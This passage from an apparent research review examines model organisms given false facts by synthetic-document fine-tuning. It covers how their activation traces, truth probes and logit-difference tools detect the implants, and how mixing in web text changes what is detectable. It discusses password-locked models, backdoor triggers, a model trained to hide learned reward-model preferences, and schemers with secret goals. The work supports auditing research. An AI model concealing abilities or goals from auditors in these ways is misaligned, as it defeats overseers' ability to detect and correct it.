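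Mixing must therefore work in some other way, most likely by rewarding the model for telling the two kinds of text apart. Without web text in the training set, a model that favours "cake" everywhere and a model that favours it only in baking documents can have exactly the same loss. Adding web text raises the first model's loss relative to the second's, because the first gives "cake" too much probability at almost every web token. The second model's behaviour should also be easy to learn, since any pretrained model can already distinguish a recipe from a football report. A small amount of web text might therefore be enough to make training favour it. This explanation is an inference, since the toy model shows only that dilution can't account for the effect of mixing.

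Minder and colleagues repeated the projection test on models trained with two web samples for every document. Removing the shift hurt predictions on the fine-tuning documents about half as much as before. The comparison may understate the improvement, because these models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have moved them further from the reference model and made the removal more disruptive. Long training therefore doesn't by itself produce a strong trace. On web text, removing the shift slightly raised the loss. The researchers had expected this, because the mixed models learned part of their shift from web text.

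### Other possible causes

When Minder and colleagues retrained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with all their weights free to change, the traces were slightly stronger than with LoRA. This suggests that LoRA doesn't cause the traces. It had been a plausible cause because it adds so few trainable weights that training might favour a crude constant shift over a more selective change.

They also connect the trace to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Their evidence is that the cake subject stayed readable even when the pretrained model was the reference. Forgetting alone would explain general damage, but not why the activations shifted towards cakes. It seems more likely that forgetting and the trace share a cause, which is that the training set lacks the other text that would have limited the change. The projection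 test also suggests that some of the apparent forgetting is reversible, because undoing the change along one direction improved Qwen's and Llama's predictions on web text.

Timing may also matter, because researchers normally add the narrow data at the end of training. But late training alone can't be enough to produce a strong trace, since the mixed models were trained on their cake documents just as late and had weaker traces.

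The bias may take hold in the first few training steps. Each document in the first batch produces a different gradient, but all the gradients share a component that favours baking. That component adds up across the batch while many of the others cancel, so the first update would already shift the model towards cakes. Stopping early would leave a weaker version of the same shift, whereas including web text from the start would change the update itself. Measuring the trace at intervals during training would test this, but the experiments described here used only finished models.

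Minder and colleagues tried to block the directions associated with the trace during training, but the trace shrank only modestly. They used concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and co-workers published in 2025. This method removes chosen directions from a model's activations throughout training, so the model can't use them to lower its loss. Working with three models and three false facts, Minder and colleagues blocked the directions of all five average difference vectors at the middle layer and trained on the same documents. The agent's grades showed an improvement in only one of the three models.

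The overfitting hypothesis could explain this failure. Blocking five directions at one layer leaves the training data unchanged, so a constant bias towards cakes still lowers the loss, and the model can represent that bias in many other directions. The method also requires training an ordinary model organism first, because the directions to block come from its trace.

### Why the shift isn't confined to cake text

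The hypothesis doesn't explain why models learn a shift that applies to all text instead of one that applies only to cake text, since both lower the loss equally on a training set of cake documents.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to give bad advice only within the training subject, but that the general solution, being misaligned everywhere, is measurably more stable and more efficient. Models fine-tuned on different bad-advice datasets also converged on the same linear representation of general misalignment. Something similar may happen with implanted facts, because a model needs only one constant vector to lean towards cakes everywhere, but needs a way of switching that vector on and off to do so only in baking text. Giving bad advice is very different from believing a false fact, however, so the comparison between general and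 narrow solutions would have to be repeated on a cake model to establish whether the same is true there.

### The broader case against narrow training

Two months before the ADL study appeared, Cloud and Slocum argued in *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, that narrow fine-tuning differs from how developers train frontier models, and that this limits what experiments with it can show. The post anticipates both parts of the overfitting hypothesis. Narrow data leave most of a model's behaviour out of the loss, so odd behaviour can develop outside the training subject with nothing to correct it. Narrow data also push the model's representations towards the concepts that matter for the task, and those concepts can then influence the model where they are normally irrelevant.

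The argument grew out of Slocum's work implanting false facts in models to build test cases for auditing methods. His models kept mentioning the facts in conversations that were only loosely related, which made the auditor's job too easy. Minder and Dumas then applied the logit lens to the models and found the implanted facts in the activations before anyone had asked a relevant question. When Slocum and his colleagues trained new models on a mixture of the synthetic documents and generic data, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less salient. The post, presented as an informal note, gives no measurements for any of this.

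Cloud and Slocum also suspect that what a model learns from narrow fine-tuning is fragile, meaning that it carries over less well to new contexts and related tasks. In reply, a researcher who had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, described a small experiment in which fine-tuned behaviour was more fragile than behaviour trained from scratch. The researcher therefore guessed that the original study had understated, by a factor of 2 to 10, how many training examples are needed to recover a hidden ability. The estimate is rough and comes from a toy task, but it is a rare attempt to measure how much artificial training makes an elicitation method look more effective than it is.

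The post also lists reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning. Some real models are narrowly trained, for instance by customers using a developer's fine-tuning service. One commenter argued that every training method except pretraining on web text is narrow and has all the same problems. The ADL results give some support to Cloud and Slocum's distinction, since ordinary chat tuning left no identifiable subject in the activation difference. It may still leave other kinds of bias.

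Another of their counterpoints is that a strong trace may sometimes be realistic. A future model that secretly pursued its own goals might represent those goals even in unrelated conversations, and a model organism with a strong trace would then be a reasonable stand-in. This is more plausible for goals than for facts, because a schemer's goal could bear on almost any task, while a fact such as the right temperature for baking a cake is rarely relevant to anything but baking.

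### What the hypothesis does not explain

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear what causes the trace and under what conditions it appears. They ran their projection test only on implanted facts in models of fewer than 2 billion parameters, although they found traces in models as large as 32 billion.

The cat model is the hardest case to explain. Making "cat" more likely would not have improved any prediction on the number sequences it was trained on. The sequences may share some statistical pattern that a model reproduces most easily by acquiring the preference of the similar model that wrote them. If so, the samples need not share a subject that a person could recognise, and a researcher could not rule out a trace by reading the training data.

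## How implanted facts compare with facts learned in pretraining

A model can hold an implanted fact in much the same way as a fact from pretraining and still bring it up far too readily. Belief is whether the model represents a claim as true, and salience is how easily the model brings it up. Chat models presumably represent the boiling point of water as true, yet they don't mention it when summarising a football report. Conversely, a model may have been trained on a lot of text about a conspiracy theory without treating it as true.

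Implanted facts in an elicitation benchmark should resemble ordinary knowledge in how firmly the model believes them and how salient they are. If the model doesn't believe a fact, the benchmark may only test whether a method can extract a claim the model has learned to recite. If the fact is too salient, the scores will be too high. Most direct comparisons with pretraining knowledge have measured belief.

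### Truth probes on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, each in its own copy of the model, and sorted them into four classes by plausibility. Egregious facts, such as baking cakes at 450°F or an inverse-cube law of gravity, contradict basic knowledge. Subtle facts, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, sound plausible until someone checks them. The other two classes are invented versions of events, one for events before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end) and one for events after it.

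The researchers trained a linear probe on each model to tell true statements from false ones. They built 200 training statements from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real things into 14 categories such as company, artist and plant. A statement was true if it gave the right category, such as calling a Colombian airline a company. The probe read the activation at layer 35 on the last token of each statement. The researchers checked that it also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

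They then applied the probe to two-option questions about the implanted fact, completing each question once with the implanted answer and once with the real one. A question counted as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real answer as false. Random classification would produce this result a quarter of the time.

Most implanted facts passed this test, but the most egregious ones did not. For those that passed, the probe now classified the original fact as false, so the training had done more than add a new claim.

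However, false facts that the researchers only stated in a system prompt also did well on this test, even though models given those prompts often abandoned the claims when challenged. The probe may detect what the model treats as true in the current context, which may not be a lasting belief. When the researchers told the models that their fine-tuning had included something false, the probe's belief rate fell more for prompted facts than for facts implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

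Probes also make mistakes on ordinary statements. A LessWrong post, *what happens when you train models on false facts*, compared several training datasets for truth probes on Llama-3 8B, and the best dataset gave a mean accuracy of 93.5%. Slocum and colleagues found that their probes were less accurate on statements written as chat replies, often classifying the false fact as true even in the original model.

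In behavioural tests, models with implanted facts usually applied them in practical tasks and indirect questions, and mostly maintained them under self-scrutiny and in a four-turn debate with a hostile second model. Egregiously false facts were less robust, especially when the researchers asked the model to find the error in a text stating the fact.

These results come from 70B models that Slocum and colleagues each trained on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 web documents. Every synthetic document began with a fixed tag. Both the mixing and the tag make a model less likely to mention the fact unprompted, so the results don't describe the unmixed organisms in which Minder and colleagues found strong traces. Slocum and colleagues report that neither measure has much effect on belief. An unmixed model would therefore probably get similar probe results, but the fact would be more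 salient.

### A stricter probe

A general truth probe might miss differences that a more specialised probe would find. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained an "adversarial" probe, whose training data include implanted falsehoods labelled as false. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single model, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on statements about 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. They included the implanted true facts to stop the probe from simply learning to recognise anything that came from synthetic documents.

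| Class of false fact | Example | General probe (70B) | Adversarial probe (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Mostly fooled | Missed all of them |
| Event before the cutoff | Kansas voters removed abortion protections | Mostly fooled | Missed three of five |
| Subtle | Roman concrete absorbs methane | Mostly fooled | Detected them |
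| Egregious | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Not fooled by the most egregious | Detected them |

The result for events after the cutoff is less impressive than it looks, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted the false claims, and the real events were surprising enough that the false versions seemed more likely. Even the original model often favored the false version. Events before the cutoff are a better test, and there the probe missed three of the five.

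When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probe detected more of the events from before the cutoff. It could now use any sign that a fact came from synthetic documents, even one unrelated to truth. SDF therefore seems to leave a mark on implanted facts that is separate from their falsity. This mark differs from the trace that Minder and colleagues measured on unrelated text, because the probe reads activations on statements about the fact.

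To save computation, the researchers didn't mix web text into this model's training data. The model trained on 40,000 documents for each of 40 facts, or 1.6 million in all, so it still wasn't a narrow organism in the usual sense. For any one fact, 39 of every 40 documents were about something else, which probably limited the bias towards any single subject. Neither probe experiment tested a model trained only on documents about cakes.

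### What the adversarial probe responds to

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study what the adversarial probe had learned. A sparse autoencoder works like a crosscoder but is trained on one model instead of two, and the directions in its dictionary are called features. The researchers trained a version of the probe on all 60 facts, compared its direction with every feature in the dictionary, and manually examined the texts that activated the 20 most closely aligned features.

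Some of the features that pointed towards "false" were what one would expect from a truth probe. One was active on false statements about geography and history, such as the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada, and another on conspiracy theories. A feature for hypothetical questions, such as how long it would take to circle the moon at a snail's pace, also pointed towards "false". The model may therefore represent some implanted facts a little like thought experiments.

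Features for normal or conventional things aligned with the probe's "true" direction. Slocum and colleagues think this comes from the many words of surprise in the synthetic documents. If so, the probe partly separates implanted falsehoods from other facts by how surprising the documents made them sound. A model could fully believe a fact and still represent it as surprising, so detecting an implanted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The evidence is also indirect, because alignment with a feature doesn't prove that the probe relies on it, and the feature labels come from the researchers' reading of example texts.

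### Why egregious falsehoods stand out

An egregious falsehood conflicts with much of what the model learned in pretraining. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the standard account of planetary orbits would be wrong, as would many worked examples in physics textbooks. The synthetic documents repeat the false law and some of its consequences, but they can't replace everything in pretraining that implies the inverse-square law. The model has therefore been trained on strong evidence for both laws, which would explain why it uses the false one in calculations but rejects it when the two are compared directly.

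Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gives to a false answer before fine-tuning predicts how well fine-tuning will implant that false fact. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their belief tests. The model's own ratings of how plausible each claim was were much less predictive.

Egregious facts also need more varied evidence. The researchers cut the "ignore below" corpus from 40,000 documents to 2,000, repeating them more often to keep the number of training steps constant. Belief on open questions fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in the more plausible facts barely fell. In another test, they put a warning at the top of every document stating that its contents were false. This weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others.

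*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a related pattern for true facts. A model fine-tuned on the identifiers of terms from a medical ontology learned the pairs more accurately when pretraining had already partly encoded them. Fine-tuning thus seems to work best when it strengthens knowledge the model already partly has.

The cake fact, the field's standard example, is unrepresentative of implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues class it as egregious, so it is among the facts least like genuine knowledge. A claim about an obscure event would be a better stand-in for a fact learned in pretraining, at least in terms of belief.

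### Comparing exposure

The cake model is trained on about 20 million tokens on one subject. Comparing this with pretraining requires knowing how many documents support an ordinary fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the main entity in a question and the main entity in its answer, for thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents mentioning both Dante and Florence.

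Facts in TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, typically had between 100 and 100,000 such documents. The largest model tested, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on the full corpus and once without the documents for selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. These models are old and the percentages are out of date, but the basic finding has lasted. *RPDR* (2026) still starts from the difficulty models have with rarely mentioned facts.

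Kandpal and colleagues' counts include many documents that mention both entities without answering the question. In a hand-checked sample, only 33% contained enough information to answer it. At that rate, 40,000 documents that all support a claim correspond to about 120,000 documents in their count, so the cake fact gets slightly more exposure than the best-documented facts in the typical TriviaQA range.

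The difference in concentration is far greater. Suppose an ordinary fact appears in 10,000 documents of 500 tokens each, in a pretraining corpus of 300 billion tokens. Those documents make up one part in 60,000 of the corpus, and many of them mention the fact only in passing. In an unmixed cake corpus, every document is about baking cakes, and mixing in an equal amount of web text only halves that share.

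If the overfitting hypothesis is right, implanted facts are unusually salient mainly because of their share of the training data, not because of how many times the model was trained on them.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model believe a false fact without training it on that fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many different false facts, placing each document's fact in a special tag before the text. At test time, they put a new false fact in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. They hoped the model would treat the new fact as something it already knew.

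The belief rate is the share of answers that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unseen facts, it rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On indirect questions and numerical estimates, the trained model came close to models trained by ordinary SDF on the fact in question, except for events after the cutoff. Ordinary SDF still produced stronger belief when a user pushed back. Belief may also be harder to implant in larger models, since a 27-billion-parameter model usually followed the tagged fact but cited the prompt as its source.

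Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the models privately registered the facts as false. They applied the J-lens at the end of the tag and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the averages over layers 16 to 28:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
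| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A false fact from another SDF model | 0.324 |
| Trained on tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

By the J-lens count, a fact implanted by ordinary SDF looks the same as a true fact in the original model. This is compatible with the adversarial probe's results because the probe can use any linear difference between facts, including how surprising they sound, while the J-lens count only detects a difference that the model would express in words for falsehood.

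A low count is weaker evidence of belief for the model trained on tagged facts, because the training made the models less likely to register falsehood in general. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and just over 0.3 for the trained ones. The count predicted which facts the model would defend against a user's objections only after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. But that stage may simply have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag.

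Ordinary SDF also affected models' answers about things unrelated to the implanted fact. The researchers asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, but models trained on a single false fact gave it 34%. Training on tagged facts raised it to only 12%. SDF can therefore make a model more likely to treat unfamiliar things as real, so a benchmark built on such models may differ from one built on ordinary knowledge in more ways than the salience of one fact.

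The tagged facts at test time were new to the model, so its weights can't contain a bias towards their subjects. A model can therefore act on a fact it wasn't narrowly trained on, apparently without representing it as false. This setup isn't a usable test of elicitation, because the fact has to be in the prompt.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a fact learned in pretraining with the same fact learned by fine-tuning, in models that believe it equally strongly. Slocum and colleagues compare implanted facts with different facts from pretraining, so any difference may come from the choice of facts. *Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer. It continues a model's pretraining on data containing controlled amounts of false claims, and probes the model at several checkpoints to see when its beliefs change. But it doesn't test whether equally strong beliefs differ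 in salience, which is the question for benchmarks.

Matching two models on how often they answer correctly may not be enough for a fair comparison. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied 70 kinds of factual relation in eleven models and found that some are much easier than others to read from activations with a linear method. They fine-tuned models to give some subjects new labels, such as "crab" for Paris, then tested whether the models gave the same label to other subjects with the same original answer, such as Munich, which is also in Europe. The models generalised better when the original relation was more linearly readable, even after controlling for recall accuracy and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining. Facts learned in pretraining therefore do not provide a single standard for judging implanted facts.

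A direct test could use an invented fact that appears nowhere in the corpus. Researchers would pretrain two models on the same data, except that the first model's data would also have documents about the fact scattered through it. They would then implant the fact in the second model by SDF. They would adjust the number of documents until both models passed the same belief tests equally often, then compare how often each model mentioned the fact unprompted and how well elicitation methods worked on each. The second model, before SDF, would also serve as the reference model that ADL normally lacks for pretraining knowledge.

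The experiment would be expensive, and the two pretraining runs would need the same starting weights and data order to keep their activations comparable. Small differences could still grow during training and obscure the effect of the fact. A cheaper version could add the documents late in pretraining, while the model is still learning from a broad corpus. If implanted facts are salient because their training data is concentrated, a model that learned the fact from broad data should show little or no trace of it on unrelated text, even though it learned the fact just as firmly.

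## Mixing in unrelated data

If implanted facts are too salient because their training data are so concentrated, the obvious remedy is to add text about other subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that this removes most of the trace of fine-tuning in three small models. Later studies with other test models and tools found that mixing often makes no difference and sometimes makes a trained behaviour easier to find.

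### Up to two web samples per document

Minder and colleagues ran the experiment on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Every training set contained 40,000 synthetic documents about one false fact. They added up to 80,000 samples from C4, a public collection of web text, so the ratio of synthetic documents to C4 samples ranged from 1:0 to 1:2. At each ratio, they measured the trace by token relevance and steering similarity, and belief in the false fact by the false fact alignment score.

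The paper's main text says the results cover three facts, but the caption of the results figure says five. Three is probably right, since a footnote lists them as the cake, Kansas and Relyvrio facts.

At a ratio of 1:0.1, or just 4,000 web samples, the trace was much weaker. In Qwen and Gemma it kept shrinking with more web text, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen at every ratio. In Llama the trace fell to the baseline at 1:0.1, but the model's belief in the false facts also fell. Belief fell considerably less in Qwen and Gemma. By 1:2, steering had almost no measurable effect in any of the three models.

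The steering result at high ratios is partly an artefact of the score, which compares a model's answers with samples of its training data. Those samples became less similar to one another as the share of web text grew, which suggests that they included the web text. Suppose a steered answer about cakes has a similarity of 0.6 to the cake documents and an unsteered answer 0.3, and both have a similarity of 0.2 to web text. The gap is 0.3 when the answers are compared with the cake documents alone. It shrinks to 0.1 when they are compared with a 1:2 mixture, because the averages are 0.33 and 0.23, even though the model is as biased towards cakes as before. The same effect would shrink the gap by only about 9% at 1:0.1, so it can't explain the large early drop. It also affects token relevance less, because the grader relies mainly on a description of the training objective.

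At a 1:1 mix, no agent had an average grade above 2. An agent that always answered "cake baking" and never mentioned a specific claim would average 2. Mixing therefore stopped the agents from regularly recovering details, but they may still have identified the topic fairly often.

The loss of belief makes Llama's result hard to interpret. When Minder and colleagues trained on fewer documents, the trace and the belief weakened together, and the same may have happened here. But Llama was trained on all 40,000 documents at every ratio, and it is unclear why adding 4,000 web samples would have interfered with learning them. Slocum and colleagues found that mixing had little effect on belief in 70B models, so the trade-off may be milder in larger models, though their belief tests were different.

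### The document tag

Along with mixing, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a fixed tag to stop models from bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. They masked the tag in the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce it but can learn to use it as a cue. When a document begins with the tag, a bias towards baking words improves the model's predictions of the text that follows. A user's question about healthcare careers doesn't begin with the tag, so a model that has learned the cue should be less likely to bring up Relyvrio.

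If the overfitting hypothesis is right, the tag should work best when combined with web text, because only untagged text penalises a model for favouring baking words everywhere.

However, a bias that depends on the tag is still in the model. ADL might find a stronger trace on web pages that begin with the tag, but an outside auditor wouldn't know to add it. Some of the bias may show even without the tag, as it did in the backdoored whale model, where Petrowitsch and colleagues could identify the subject using text that didn't contain the trigger.

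### Mixing at a matched expression rate

If mixing weakens both the trace and the trained behaviour, comparing mixed and unmixed models can't show whether the behaviour is harder to detect or just weaker. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by matching models on expression rate, the share of relevant prompts on which a model shows its trained behaviour.

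The researchers studied three behaviours, each in its own family of models. One family treated eight false facts about baking cakes as true, another favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up, and the third mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military. For each family, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the versions trained in different ways expressed the behaviour at similar rates on a validation set. On a separate test set, nearly all the versions had rates within six percentage points of a common reference version. The exceptions were the cake models made by SDF from OLMo2-1B, the main base model. Their rates were slightly lower.

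Even if the versions match on relevant prompts, one that also shows the behaviour elsewhere would reveal it in ordinary output. The researchers therefore ran every version on unrelated prompts, where the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of answers on average and never in more than 1%. They also gave samples of ordinary output to a language model and asked it to guess the behaviour. Its guesses were moderately accurate for the OLMo submarine models made by SDF, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

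They trained the models in three ways: SDF, imitation of example chats, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies. For each method, they trained one version without unrelated data and one with it mixed in at 1:1, using C4 text for SDF and a public chat dataset, HelpSteer3, for the other two. Three behaviours and three methods give nine pairs of unmixed and mixed models, or eight without the submarine SDF models.

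For each pair, the researchers applied an activation oracle to activations from unrelated prompts. A language model that didn't know the behaviour then tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. Mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two of the eight comparisons, substantially raised it in two, and made little or no difference in four.

Chance variation between training runs could produce this pattern. To check, the researchers retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders, and the scores barely changed. But most methods scored poorly on the cake models anyway, which left little room for variation, and the researchers did not repeat the test on the other two families, so some of the four large changes could still be noise.

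The other readouts are less informative. Many logit-lens scores fell below the noise floor, which the researchers estimated by scoring each family's tokens against the other families' behaviours. In the usable comparisons, mixed models tended to be somewhat harder to read, as in the earlier study. The steering results were too sparse to support a conclusion.

Szablewski and colleagues also tested mixing on "student" models, which learned a behaviour by imitating the outputs of one of the trained models. Mixing changed the oracle's accuracy by very different amounts, depending on how the researchers had trained the teacher:

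| Teacher's training | Average change in the student's oracle accuracy with mixing |
|---|---|
| Example chats | −17.4 points |
| SDF | +9.8 points |
| DPO after the model was finished | −1.7 points |
| DPO within ordinary post-training | −0.2 points |

Mixing in unrelated data therefore does not always make a model organism a harder test. A benchmark designer who assumes that it makes scores conservative could end up with scores that are too high or too low.

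### A trace in the output scores

Even when mixing weakens the trace that ADL can read, another tool may still find it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, known as logits. This requires a reference model, as ADL does, but no access to either model's internals. For a context $x$ and a token $v$, the logit difference is

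$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the token's logit in the fine-tuned or reference model. In each context, the method lists the $K$ tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token makes the list, over the first $T$ positions of $N$ web texts:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[v \in S^{(n,t)}\big]$$

Here $S^{(n,t)}$ is the list for position $t$ of text $n$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the token is on that list and 0 otherwise. The method returns the tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues suggest using 1,000 texts and 30 positions, which gives 30,000 contexts, with lists of 100 tokens.

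The method can detect changes too small to show in a model's writing. If "cake" has a probability of one in ten million at some point in a football report, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 3, its probability rises about twentyfold, to roughly one in 500,000. The model will still almost never write it, but "cake" will appear on the list if few other logits rose as much.

A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would be on a list of 100 in about 0.07% of contexts. For a cake model, "Technique" was on the list in 20.1% of contexts and "Frozen" in 9.6%. "Frozen" hints at an actual claim, since frozen butter is one of the implanted baking tips. For the Taboo model with the secret word "smile", the list included "selfies" and "photographs", although the model was trained to avoid the secret word.

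Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on cake models at mixing ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent that saw its tokens earned better grades than one that saw ADL's. The comparison covers one false fact in one model, Qwen3 1.7B. It also uses the logit-lens version of ADL. Minder and colleagues had obtained better results with the Patchscope version, so Diff Mining's lead over the best version of ADL may be smaller.

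Diff Mining may lead partly because it counts tokens in separate contexts, while ADL averages activations before decoding them. Mixing may train a model to favour baking words only where they are somewhat plausible, such as in instructions or product descriptions. If 5% of web contexts are like this, averaging over all contexts dilutes the shift twentyfold. A token that Diff Mining lists in those 5% is still listed about 75 times as often as chance would predict. Diff Mining also uses the model's final output, whereas ADL normally uses the middle layer, and Minder and colleagues had found more relevant tokens at later layers. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

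Diff Mining can also group the tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts, using non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group concerned baking and another coding. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capitals, which matched the headings in the synthetic documents, so some of the trace comes from the documents' format.

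A harder test used a public copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game. Its developers had trained it on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer (reward models score a language model's answers during training), then trained it to hide what it had learned. Kocher and colleagues found matches among the top tokens for at least a third of the claims. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, for instance, and one claim concerned code in that programming language. Other matches were looser, such as "Tech" for a claim about discussions of technology. Since the 52 claims cover many subjects, some tokens would match by chance, and the comparison has no control for this. Still, chance probably doesn't explain why "Kotlin" or "chocolate" ranked near the top on random web text.

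The choice of web text also affects which traces appear. When the researchers used multilingual text, colour words rose to the top, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. Grade-school maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a claim about how to write probabilities. An experimenter who finds no trace using one collection of text may find one using another.

### What the added text leaves behind

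The model also learns from the added text. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show three biases in answering medical questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. For each bias, they trained models by supervised fine-tuning and by DPO, with and without an equal amount of general chat, which gives six pairs.

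To measure how natural the trained models' reasoning was, the researchers had each trained model and the original model solve the same school maths problems. A language model was given a few labelled examples and then tried to tell which model had written each solution. They converted its accuracy to a score, where 1 means the trained model's solutions are indistinguishable from the original model's. Chat mixing lowered the score in all six pairs, by 0.028 to 0.157.

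The likely cause is the style of the chat data. The preferred replies in the main dataset were heavily formatted, and 11.1% of the trained models' solutions used bullet points, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. Training on a dataset of terser replies also made the models' reasoning less natural, but in a different way. They wrote about half as many lines as the original and used less first-person narration.

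These models had almost no trace for mixing to remove. On a scale where 1 means that Patchscope finds no tokens related to the bias, every training method scored at least 0.989 without mixing. The overfitting hypothesis could explain this. Wang, Bau and Wallace computed the loss only on the answer to each question. A constant bias towards medical words would have done little to help predict those answers, whereas a cake model is trained to predict every word of every document.

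Kocher and colleagues found that adding more web text often had the side effect of raising the logits of pornographic and vulgar tokens. They suggest that such language is common in web text and that the original chat training had suppressed it. A method that compares models could therefore identify a mixed organism by its mixing data, without detecting anything about the implanted fact.

### Why the results disagree

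Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and let the model's belief in the implanted fact vary, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data to keep the behaviour fixed. If mixing made a behaviour harder to learn, Szablewski and colleagues may have needed a higher learning rate or more data for the mixed version, which could have restored some of the trace.

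A later measurement fits this explanation. Wang, Bau and Wallace applied their Patchscope test to 19 of the 21 OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues. The missing two are presumably the submarine models left out earlier, so the 19 should include both the mixed and the unmixed SDF cake model. The SDF cake models scored about 75% to 78%, where 100% means no relevant tokens. If that range covers both, mixing in an equal amount of web text changed the score by at most a few points once the expression rates were similar.

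Weaker implantation could explain much of the Llama result, but it can't explain everything Minder and colleagues found, because Qwen and Gemma lost much of their trace while keeping most of their belief in the implanted fact. A direct test would be to train the mixed Llama model longer, until its belief in the fact matched the unmixed model's, and then measure the trace again.

The studies also mixed in different types of text. Minder and colleagues used only web text, while the later studies used mostly chat. Chat data doesn't seem to fail consistently. The student models all learned from transcripts, so the researchers presumably mixed in the same chat data throughout, yet the oracle's accuracy fell sharply for one group of students and rose for another. Text type may still matter, because a model trained on cake documents and web text learns to separate those two but doesn't learn how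 to treat a chat. Szablewski and colleagues collected their activation differences for steering and the logit lens on chat data, where a bias may remain even after web text is mixed into training. But this can't explain the Patchscope scores of the SDF cake models, because Wang, Bau and Wallace measured those on web text.

The type of behaviour might also matter. Minder and colleagues tested mixing only on false facts, while two of the three later families had a preference or a fixation. If mixing worked especially well on false facts, it should have clearly weakened the trace in the cake family, which did have false facts. The similar Patchscope scores suggest that it did not, though one base model is weak evidence.

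The choice of readout probably explains part of the disagreement. Of the tools in the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens is the closest to ADL's token readouts, and its usable results tended in the same direction as those of Minder and colleagues. The inconsistent results came from activation oracles, which can use any pattern in the activations that they were trained to interpret. Mixing might weaken the average shift towards a subject while leaving, or even strengthening, other patterns that an oracle can use. The Diff Mining comparison also shows that how much of a trace appears to remain in a mixed model depends on the tool.

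### When mixing is worth doing

Mixing in web text reliably weakens the average activation difference when researchers use SDF to implant a false fact in a small model and keep the number of documents fixed. The evidence doesn't show that it reliably makes a fact harder to elicit in general, or makes a model organism resemble a model that learned the fact in pretraining.

The published advice conflicts. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while the model still learns its objective. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to. The two groups started from different models, cake models with a strong trace and medical models with almost none. An experimenter can find out which case applies by first training an unmixed version and testing it with more than one tool.

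If there is a trace to remove, the experimenter should check that the mixed version has learned the fact as firmly as the unmixed version, retrain it if necessary, and then repeat the tests. For chat data, having the original model write the replies might keep the added text from teaching the model organism a new style. None of these mixing experiments did this.

The measurements on other model organisms also stopped at two unrelated samples for each one on the subject. They therefore can't show whether the tenfold chat mixing used by Cywiński and colleagues weakened the trace further or mainly changed how their models write.

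## Other ways to train more realistic test models

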